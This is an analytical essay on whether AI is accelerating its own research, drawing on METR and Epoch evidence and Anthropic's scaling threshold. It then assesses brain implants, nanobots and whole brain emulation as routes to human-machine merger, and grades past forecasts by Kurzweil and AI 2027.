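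Later models have so far supported only part of this objection. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no other change, but that the unreleased models rule this out because they kept improving at a faster rate. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it. A slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data quite well. So some acceleration remains even after allowing for a jump, but a few models over a few months are not enough to measure it precisely.

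Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores are the main evidence Anthropic left unredacted, not METR's main evidence overall. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks METR was naive about the graph, but it can't persuade people who don't already trust METR's judgement.

### One company and easily graded tasks

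Comparing Anthropic with its rivals instead of its own past also makes the acceleration look smaller. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models were. A company that is behind can copy what others do, so its progress can speed up without help from AI. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

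The estimated acceleration depends considerably on the choice of baseline. dprkay reads the graph as showing that Anthropic's scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If the company would normally have gained 20 points a year, the acceleration would be only 1.45 times. However, catching up becomes a less convincing explanation once a company has models better than any the public has seen. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

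Anthropic's index also consists largely of tasks that a computer can grade. AI companies train their models heavily on such tasks, so scores may rise faster than usefulness in ordinary work. METR limits its claim to "well-specified tasks" for this reason. But METR thinks the index may sometimes understate progress. Scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

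### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

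In August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this, partly because its models were doing so well on its tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement. METR used the company's private figures and got a speedup of 1.97 times, just below the twofold threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

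Anthropic's share-offering documents then changed within days. On 2 November, the company warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the warning concerned the next generation of models and that Anthropic did not think any current model had crossed the threshold. The company also admitted that it had once failed to notice a large increase in its research speed as it happened, and might do so again. Rodriguez reports that the company said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

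This brings Anthropic's official position close to METR's, but it isn't independent confirmation. The two organisations used much of the same data, and a company can meet the threshold either by observing faster progress or by expecting it. The threshold also doesn't require AI to work alone, and Anthropic says it will keep people involved in developing its most advanced models.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

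Progress sped up before AI did much AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for acceleration on four measures: Epoch's index, METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, a combined score from mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and compared how well each predicted the next six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a definite date.

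Three of the four measures had accelerated. Overall, two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Reasoning models performed better immediately, then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. That test allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on training for such conditions. But its data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change would have been hard to detect.

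Epoch's result shows that a new training method can double the pace of progress without AI doing the research. A doubling at Anthropic is therefore not, by itself, evidence of recursive self-improvement. METR needs its evidence on causes as well as its graph, and the public can't examine that evidence.

Epoch's public index also shows no second acceleration as large as Anthropic's. In September, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. But the index leaves out unreleased models, and one company can speed up for a while before it affects the industry's best score.

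Ramez Naam argues that even the public tests give too optimistic a picture. In his September essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he found little improvement on research tasks taken from OpenAI's own work. In his November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses newer data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI, and finds that real work is much messier than test problems and that AI can handle only much shorter pieces of it. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict.

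Naam's evidence is closer to actual research than an index of test scores is, but he looks at what an AI system can finish alone, while METR asks how fast a whole company makes progress when people use AI. An assistant that can only do two-hour tasks could still double a researcher's output if most of the work breaks into two-hour tasks. Naam also has little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not published the kind of detail OpenAI has. His evidence counts more against the prediction that AI will soon do all the research than against METR's claim that AI already helps a great deal.

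A small experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), points to the same distinction. They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and authors may judge a rival version of their own work harshly. Still, the agents lacked the judgement that people at Anthropic mostly still supply, as when a researcher tries ten ideas on Claude and keeps the one that works.

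### One-off or compounding?

The first year of faster progress is consistent with several different futures. These scenarios assume that Anthropic's old pace was 15 points a year and its new pace is 29. If the Mythos training run brought a one-time jump, the gain over the next year should fall back towards 15 points. If the faster pace holds, the gain should be about 29. If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, the gain should be clearly larger than 29, and larger again the year after.

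Even a steady pace of 29 points would mean that AI's contribution was growing. Cotra argues that as ideas get harder to find, AI has to keep adding more to researchers' productivity just to maintain the new pace, unless compute starts to grow faster. A one-off improvement in AI tools would therefore produce a speed-up that fades.

Tom Davidson separates two conclusions that people have drawn from METR's work. In Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, he takes it as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The second conclusion depends on three links in the loop:

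- **From better models to more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, since a moderate improvement in models brought a large increase in useful labour.
- **From more labour to more research effort overall.** He has changed his mind only slightly here. More labour has already helped to double the pace, which rules out the view that a shortage of experimental compute would prevent any large gain. But the shortage could still become serious later.
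- **From more research effort to better models.** Part of the recent acceleration may have come from progress simply getting easier, for example through training on problems with checkable answers. That would make this link stronger than he had thought.

He adds that people who doubt AI's role still have to explain the faster progress, so they should raise their estimate of the third link instead. That follows only if they accept that the speedup is real and lasting. Someone who thinks the scores reflect one large training run, or an unusually slow period beforehand, doesn't need to raise their estimate of either link.

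METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. It also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further recently, as they would in a compounding loop. Test scores alone will be slow to show whether such a loop exists. Epoch had several years of data, but found that for any single measure, several accelerating curves predicted about as well as its two straight lines.

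A company could learn more by giving one research team a fixed amount of compute and successively better AI models. If each new model raised the team's rate of progress by at least as much as the last, the loop would be getting stronger without new chips. If the gains shrank, the team would probably be limited by its compute or by the ideas still available. The experiment would also need to include problems that are hard to score, because a loop that works only on checkable tasks might never produce the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found missing.

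Outsiders will have a simpler test if Anthropic releases the models that METR studied. If those models are as far ahead as the company's index suggests, the best score on Epoch's public index should start rising noticeably faster. If that score keeps rising by 14 to 16 points a year, it is more likely that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or that its index overstates its progress.

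## Whether humans will merge with machines

Whether people will merge with machines depends mostly on surgery, neuroscience and medical regulation, which change much more slowly than software, so the evidence from Anthropic is little help in judging it. The answer also depends on the kind of merger, because the word covers three different technologies.

Brain implants work through electrodes that a surgeon or surgical robot puts in place. Kurzweil expects that machines small enough to travel in the bloodstream will do the same job far more thoroughly. Whole brain emulation would copy the brain, but not the body, into software.

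| Route | What someone would have to build | What exists in late 2026 | How well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain implants | A safe, lasting link that is faster than hands and speech | Implants that let a few dozen paralysed people control computers, and one device on sale in China | Well supported as medicine, unproven as a way to make healthy people more capable |
| Nanoscale devices | Huge numbers of tiny machines that read and write signals throughout the cortex | Early experiments in mice | Speculation |
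| Whole brain emulation | A complete map of one person's brain and a model that behaves as it does | Wiring maps of a worm and of fruit flies, and simplified simulations | Serious research in small animals, speculation for humans |

### Why Kurzweil, Musk and Altman expect a merger

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s nanobots will enter the brain through its capillaries, without surgery, and connect the upper layers of the neocortex to simulated neurons online. The neocortex is the outer sheet of the brain and does much of our abstract thinking. He says our ancestors gained language and art when their neocortex grew, but the skull limited that growth. He notes that computers have no such limit and that digital circuits run at billions of cycles a second, while neurons run at a few hundred. He expects human intelligence to expand a millionfold by 2045.

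Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, is more concerned with communication. He wants people to be "symbiotic with AI" and thinks they have a bandwidth problem. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said. "It's just too slow" (quoted in Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*). If he is right, people won't be able to keep up with AI unless they get a faster link to it.

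Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a different reason in his 2017 essay "The Merge". He expected conflict if two species both wanted to be dominant and only one could be, so he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He has since co-founded Merge Labs, which announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026, with OpenAI as its largest investor. The company plans to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, and hopes to avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue.

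An implant that doubled typing speed would help with Musk's problem but not Altman's. People who can communicate quickly don't necessarily want the same things, and an implant could leave its user dependent on the company that runs its software. Altman's argument depends on a link giving people and AI systems shared interests, but the essay doesn't really explain why it would.

### Has the merger already begun?

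Altman also wrote that the merge had "already started". He argued that phones direct what people do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. AI assistants have made this claim easier to believe, since many people now use them for writing and planning they used to do themselves.

A respectable philosophical argument supports the idea of human-machine merger. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for the other visitor. A phone that someone always carries and automatically trusts could be part of that person's mind for the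 same reason.

By this definition, people merged with technology long ago, perhaps when they learned to write. If carrying a phone is enough, no future event could show that Altman was wrong. The claim predicts something only if it includes an effect that we wouldn't expect from ordinary heavy use of a tool. For example, people might let an AI assistant make important decisions without checking them, or do worse after losing it than people who never had one. Researchers could test both, but a positive result would show dependence and give no reason to expect brain implants. If phones and speech already work well enough, healthy people have less reason to accept surgery.

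### What implants can do

Neuralink implanted its device in its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. It had 21 participants two years later, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which draws on the company's own publications, and more than 30 by November 2026. On 25 November it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, which gathers evidence for an application to sell a device. The trial, called LINK, is for people paralysed by ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary movement. The implant remains experimental and doesn't cure paralysis, as Silverman (2026) explains in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

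The implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads thinner than a hair, according to MeteoWeb's *Neuralink ottiene il via libera della FDA per lo studio clinico decisivo* (2026). A robot inserts them into the motor cortex, which plans and controls movement. When the participant tries to move a hand, the electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons, the chip transmits it wirelessly, and software turns it into cursor movements.

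China was the first country to approve an invasive brain-computer interface (BCI) for sale. ECNS's *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device* (2026) describes the system, called NEO, which lets people with spinal injuries in the neck grasp objects with an air-powered glove. Its electrodes lie outside the dura mater, the tough membrane around the brain, so they don't damage brain tissue. Qazinform's *China greenlights world's first invasive brain implant* reports that surgeons had used NEO in 36 trial procedures and that every patient's grip improved to some degree. The first commercial patient received the implant in Shanghai in July, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026). Controlling a glove is valuable to someone who can't hold a cup, but it is still far from merging a human mind with AI.

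Neuralink says that several participants control a cursor as well as an able-bodied person with a mouse, at 8 to 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. In the company's test, people click on target squares in a grid. Each correct click in a 30-by-30 grid selects one of 900 squares and conveys about 9.8 bits, so 10 bits per second is roughly one correct click per second.

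These scores depend heavily on the task. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* used a different pointing test, on which people using an ordinary mouse reached only about 5 to 6 bits per second. With Brainfingers, a headband that requires no surgery, they reached less than 0.5. Implants clearly outperform at least some devices worn on the head, but so far they have only roughly matched a mouse.

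Text is slower. In a trial by BrainGate, a long-running American research programme, two paralysed people typed by attempting finger movements. One reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Neuralink participants have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining that each finger controls certain letters.

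Speech decoders read the brain activity that would normally move the lips, tongue and jaw. In 2024 Card and colleagues, at the University of California, Davis, reported a decoder that got 97.5% of words right for a man with ALS, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. They later reported that he had used it at home for thousands of hours over nearly two years, at about 56 words a minute, with over 99% of words correct in formal tests. The result is remarkable for someone whose family could barely understand him, but it comes from one person and is slower than ordinary conversation. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute in its own speech trial, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

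### Surgery and wear

Implanting electrodes in the cortex requires opening the skull, and the tissue around them may react for years. People's Daily's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use* lists both problems among the main difficulties, along with supplying power safely.

The best long-term safety figures come from older BrainGate implants. In 2023, Rubin and colleagues reported on 14 people who had kept theirs for an average of 872 days. They counted 68 harmful events related to the device, six of them serious, but found no infections inside the skull and no deaths or lasting disability caused by the device. The most common problem was skin irritation around the connector that passes through the scalp. Newer wireless implants don't have this connector.

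Neuralink says it has recorded no serious harmful events related to its device, but with only 21 participants, that is weak reassurance. If 13% of patients would eventually have such an event, a group that size would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none. Within weeks of Arbaugh's operation, some of the device's threads pulled back and left him with fewer working electrodes, according to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026). Neuralink changed how its software processed the signals, and his performance improved.

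Companies can also go out of business while patients still have their implants. Zheng and Meister note that this happened with the main makers of early retinal implants, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Someone who can't move or speak may reasonably accept these risks for a chance to communicate, but a healthy person has less reason to, since they can already control a computer with a mouse.

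### Would a faster link make people faster?

Musk assumes that the brain could output much more information than the fingers can convey. Zheng and Meister looked for evidence of this and found that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second, whatever people are doing. They count only the choices that matter to a task, not details such as how hard a typist strikes each key.

An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second. The rate for implants can be calculated the same way and compared with this one.

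| Method | Words a minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate finger typing | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink finger typing | 40 | 3.3 |
| Card and colleagues' speech decoder | 56 | 4.7 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | 12 |
| Person giving a talk | 160 | 13 |

If Neuralink reaches its target, its users will communicate slightly more slowly than someone giving a talk. Cursor scores of 10 bits per second look better only because they measure clicks on a grid, which can convey almost ten bits each, while a letter of English conveys about one.

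Blindfolded Rubik's cube contests suggest that people would still process information slowly if an implant bypassed their mouths and fingers. Competitors study the cube first and then solve it without seeing it, which separates looking from moving. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record-holder took in the arrangement in roughly 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, even though this required very little movement. If slow hands were the problem, studying the cube should take much less time than turning it, but top competitors spend about equal time on each.

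An implant that reads 1,024 electrodes 20,000 times a second at 10 bits each records about 205 million bits per second, some 20 million times what its user expresses. Most of that data is detail that the decoder needs but the user did not choose to express. The neuroscientist Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, compares it to a speed camera, which needs a sharp photograph of a car to read the few characters on its number plate.

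More electrodes therefore help only up to a point. According to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, Arbaugh set a personal record of 9.51 bits per second with only 15% of his electrodes working. That report comes from a fan site, and the software had improved in the meantime, but it suggests that the number of electrodes wasn't what limited him. Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits per second for its implant, but that is the device's capacity, and a person who makes choices at ten bits per second would leave most of it unused.

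### Objections to the 10-bit estimate

The figure is a rough estimate. Zheng and Meister's table also includes 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages and up to 45 for reading. These rates are higher partly because researchers count information differently. A syllable is harder to predict from the previous syllable alone than from the whole conversation, so estimates that ignore the wider context are higher. A reasonable range is probably 5 to 50 bits per second.

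Neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher information rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information*, 2025). Angle makes a similar point in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, even with only 14 joint groups, ten positions for each and ten updates a second. But this treats every position as equally likely. An elbow is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second ago, so the true figure must be much lower.

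Angle's better argument is that people want more than speed. He imagines a game in which players throw a basketball at the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and at the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each choice conveys one bit of information, and a robot could throw the ball, but the player would miss all the fun. Someone who has lost their sight wants to see their children's faces, and a spoken description is a poor substitute. This is a strong case for high-capacity medical implants, which Angle's company makes, but it doesn't support Musk's aim of helping people keep pace with AI.

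He could object that nobody has measured thought directly. Every estimate comes from people acting through an ordinary body, so they could be forming plans and meanings faster than they can express them. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that this is an open question but gives reasons to doubt that thought is enormously faster than behavior. Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold as they evolved while their main rhythms hardly changed, perhaps because those rhythms had to stay in time with muscles that still moved at the same speed. This is suggestive at best, since brain rhythms don't measure how fast anyone thinks.

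Jiang's other, more practical reason is that a decoder that reaches deeper into the brain picks up words the user is considering, reading silently or deliberately holding back. The user has to decide which of these to send. Good prediction can reduce the number of decisions, but if the software sends words without waiting for approval, they are no longer clearly the user's.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit, and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it". He may be too pessimistic, but even an implant that raised someone's output from 10 bits per second to 50 would do little to help humans keep up with AI, though it would greatly benefit the user. A language model writing 100 tokens a second produces about 400 characters, or 400 bits per second by the same measure, and a company can run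 millions of copies.

Low bandwidth matters less if the machine is good at guessing what people want. Ten bits are enough to choose one option from about a thousand, and a single choice can start a large project. Zheng and Meister give the example of a paralysed person who says "Siri: sip beer" and leaves the arm movements to a robot, and giving that command takes only a microphone.

### Can biology keep pace?

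AI models improve every few months, while an implant stays in someone's head for years. Each participant in the LINK trial will be enrolled for about 24 months, and unwire.hk cites an estimate that the FDA may then need 12 to 18 months to review an application. Even if every participant joined in January 2027, a company that waited for them all to finish couldn't expect approval before early 2030, and AI companies will have replaced their models many times by then.

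This is less damaging than it first appears, because the implant only has to carry signals, and the AI at the other end can improve without another operation. New software improved Arbaugh's device. But the brain doesn't improve, so Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies especially strongly when a person and an AI system work together. The bottleneck is the person whom the merger was supposed to keep involved.

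The pair could go faster if the person did less. Organisers of *StarCraft* video game tournaments already have to limit machines to a rate of actions that humans can manage, and Zheng and Meister expect that roads built for self-driving cars will eventually be too fast for people. A human could still set the goals and approve the results, but a manager can do that without an implant. The objection therefore works against Musk's version of merger, in which a faster connection keeps people competitive, but not against people using AI to do things they couldn't do before, since that doesn't require them to compete with machines.

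Vinge thought that extending people would be easier than building a mind from nothing, but so far AI has advanced further than implants have. AI systems are solving famous open problems in mathematics, while the best implants roughly match a computer mouse.

### Kurzweil's devices in the bloodstream

Kurzweil could answer that all this concerns the link between brain and computer, while he wants to enlarge the brain itself. Extra neurons online wouldn't need to send every step through a slow channel, just as one part of the cortex doesn't send all its activity through the fingers. They might even process a thousand lines of thought at once, which human brains can't do.

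Capillaries are a sensible route to the brain's neurons, because nearly every neuron lies within a few hundredths of a millimetre of one, but much of the technology has yet to be built. Each device must fit through capillaries about as wide as a single red blood cell, find its place, draw power, detect signals from particular neurons and transmit them through the skull without overheating the brain. It must also send signals back, and do all this for years without blocking a vessel or triggering an immune response.

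In 2025 Deblina Sarkar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported the closest thing yet. The researchers attached microscopic electronic devices to immune cells and injected them into mice. The cells carried the devices out of the bloodstream and into an inflamed part of the brain, where light from outside the head powered them to stimulate nearby neurons. This is progress in delivering devices to the brain, but they stimulated only one small region, didn't read thoughts from individual neurons, and depended on inflammation to find their target.

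A larger company, Synchron, has put electrodes inside people's blood vessels. Doctors thread its device, a metal mesh tube, through a vein in the neck to a large vein beside the motor cortex. This avoids opening the skull, but the mesh is far too big to reach the capillaries, and it records from large groups of neurons.

The hardest problem is that nobody knows what signals an artificial stretch of neocortex should exchange with a real one, and even perfect devices would not solve it. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another, which would work only if the pattern suited the second pianist's hands, muscles and past practice. Jiang leaves open the possibility that facts might be easier to transfer than skills. So far, writing to the brain has mostly meant restoring crude sensations. The PRIMA retinal implant is one of the most successful examples.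 In results from 2025, 26 of the 32 people who completed a year with it had clearly better vision, although what they saw was still limited and colourless.

Kurzweil expects AI to solve these problems, so his date for merger depends partly on his date for human-level AI. An intelligence explosion might well help design such devices. But researchers would still have to test them in living brains, and Luuk's simulations show that smarter researchers gain little when each test is slow. Nobody has built a nanobot that does what Kurzweil describes, so there is no performance trend to extrapolate.

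### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation has a clearer research plan. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides the work into recording the activity of a living brain, mapping its structure, and building a model that reproduces both. A model counts as an emulation only if it produces the same behaviour as the original brain through the same internal causes, and as a simulation if only the behaviour matches.

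The structural maps, called connectomes, have improved most. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and use AI to trace every neuron from one slice to the next. People then correct the AI's mistakes. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections.

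In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The sample, only about a five-hundredth of the mouse's brain, contains more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million connections. The researchers had first recorded about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so the data link structure to activity in the same animal, which is extremely rare.

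Mapping a whole human brain would be very expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome, published in 1986, and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The price would have to fall another 8,600-fold to bring the total down to $1 billion, which would take about 70 years at the average pace since 1986. AI now does much of the tracing, however, and could speed up the decline considerably.

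The images would also take up a lot of space. The cubic millimetre of mouse brain produced about 1.6 petabytes of data. At the same resolution, a human brain, which is roughly 1.2 million times larger, would produce about 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes. The finished model could be far smaller. Zheng and Meister estimate about five bits for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, or about 60 terabytes in total. Researchers have also run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large computer clusters, though with very simplified neurons. Computing power is therefore not the main obstacle, although memory and the connections between chips are still limitations.

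The main obstacle is that a wiring diagram doesn't show how the brain works. Electron microscope images reveal little about which chemicals a connection uses or how strong it is, and nobody knows which of these details an emulation needs. Researchers would ideally get the missing information by recording the living brain, but no one has recorded every electrical spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. If each of Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes followed one neuron, the implant would cover about one in 84 million neurons in the human brain.

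Worm models now reproduce particular behaviours, and whole-brain fly models reproduce some known patterns of activity. These results make emulating a small animal's brain a reasonable goal. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so more money and staff could make a real difference. But this evidence is not enough to predict when a human brain might be emulated.

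### Would the copy be the same person?

Detailed brain mapping currently requires a dead brain. Anyone who used a future version of the technique to escape death would have to decide whether waking up as software counts as surviving.

Chalmers set out both sides of whether a person could survive becoming digital in *The Singularity*. Suppose a scanner makes a digital copy of Dave's brain without harming him. Dave and the copy can then have different experiences, so they seem to be two people. If the copy isn't Dave while he is alive, it is hard to see how killing him would turn it into Dave. On the other hand, suppose doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with a circuit that does exactly the same job, until his brain is entirely artificial after 100 months. He feels no different after any of these operations, so it seems odd to say that one of them killed him.

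Kurzweil relies on replacing the brain gradually, which he compares to the way the body constantly replaces its own molecules. This is more persuasive than a sudden copy, but the line between them is hard to draw. Doctors who replaced 1% of the brain every second would finish in under two minutes, and the result would look much like destroying the brain and building a duplicate. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that whether a future person is strictly us matters less than people think, and that we should care instead about whether that person has our memories, intentions and character.

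No experiment could settle whether a copy of a person's mind would be that person, because a good copy would sincerely claim to be the original either way, but experiments could show whether the copy was good. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably make up an answer, while a true emulation would remember the event or say that it couldn't. Chatbots that imitate the dead, including one that Kurzweil made from his father's writings, are like the diary-trained model and are not true emulations.

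The identity objection casts doubt on the promise that people will personally live on in machines, but it doesn't make emulation less likely. A software copy of a good engineer could do the engineer's work whether or not it was the same person. The objection may also apply to Kurzweil's bloodstream devices. They would leave the original brain in place, but he expects the artificial part of human intelligence to far exceed the biological part. If the original neurons then died, the system would lose little of its ability, but it isn't clear that the person would have survived.

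## How earlier predictions turned out, and what experts expect now

Nobody can check Kurzweil's prediction of bloodstream devices yet, because he expects them in the 2030s. But many of his older predictions can now be checked, and so can some confident statements about what AI would not be able to do.

### Kurzweil's score

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains 147 predictions for 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded them himself and counted 127 as correct, or 86%. Dan Luu, who compared the records of several futurists in *Futurist predictions*, notes that people often repeat this figure, including the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis.

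Other graders were much less generous. *Assessing Kurzweil* compares several independent assessments of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and concludes that he can't claim more than 50% accuracy. The harshest graders, from an outside group called Youtopia, judged 30% of the predictions true and 57% false.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did considerably worse, according to *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that volunteers marked 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and couldn't decide about the other 10%. He had expected, for example, that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images so lifelike that people couldn't tell whether the other person was in the room.

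Undecidable predictions can't explain why Kurzweil graded his own predictions higher than outsiders did. Youtopia's graders left about 13% undecided, and counting all of those as correct would raise his score only to 43%. He and the outsiders must have interpreted many of the same predictions differently. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* discusses his prediction that computers would disappear by 2010. It is false if taken literally, but someone can call it true by taking "disappear" to mean that chips are now inside so many other objects that we hardly notice them.

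Instructions made the volunteers' marking of the 2019 predictions more consistent but didn't remove this problem. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* asked them to judge only whether a statement was accurate, however trivial or specific it was. "There will be a major pandemic in 2018" would be false or weakly false, but changing "in" to "around" would make it true or weakly true.

A percentage also doesn't show how hard the predictions were. Luu credits the economist Bryan Caplan with 100% accuracy, which Caplan achieved mainly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones. Kurzweil's predictions were much bolder, and most of them could have failed in many ways, so even 30% is far better than chance. *Assessing Kurzweil* reasonably calls him an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself.

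A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* who had graded some of the earlier predictions thought Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Speech transcription, translation apps and glasses with live captions have arrived, though several years late. This is only one reader's impression, but if it is right, Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI deserves more weight than his dates for human-machine merger, which depend heavily on hardware and biology.

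Vinge's period of 2005 to 2030 has about four years left, but his main estimate, thirty years from 1993, has already failed.

### Do forecasters expect AI within their own lifetimes?

Kurzweil and Vinge are unusual forecasters, so their records may be a poor guide to anyone else's. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts contradicted each other considerably, and experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

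Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to how they had built and interpreted a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. Their paper therefore doesn't show that experts know no more than other people.

The preference for dates 15 to 25 years away is still suspicious, because such dates are close enough to be exciting and far enough away that few people will remember a failed prediction. However, the database contains only predictions that people chose to make, and someone who thinks AI is two centuries away has less reason to say so.

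There is little evidence that forecasters choose dates because they want to live to see the AI they predict. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that most favourable predictions about a radical technology put it just within the predictor's lifetime. If this were true of AI, a 70-year-old would predict a much shorter wait than a 30-year-old. In AI Impacts' data, the correlation between age and predicted wait is only −0.017, so age explains about 0.03% of the variation. Armstrong and Sotala also found little sign of the effect, using a different method.

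The claim may be truer of human-machine merger. The claim goes back to the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who compared the dates people predicted for copying a mind into a computer with the dates when they would turn seventy. According to AI Impacts, she found a strong match. People who hope to escape death by uploading their minds have an obvious reason to want the technology to arrive within their lifetimes. But this account is third-hand, and her survey was small and informal.

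### AI 2027 and its changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The scenario is easier to grade than Kurzweil's books because it includes many specific numbers.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a development the scenario expected in 12 months would take about 18. The figure varies with the method, since averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group thinks the category figures are more informative. At 65% of the predicted pace, the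 advance from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

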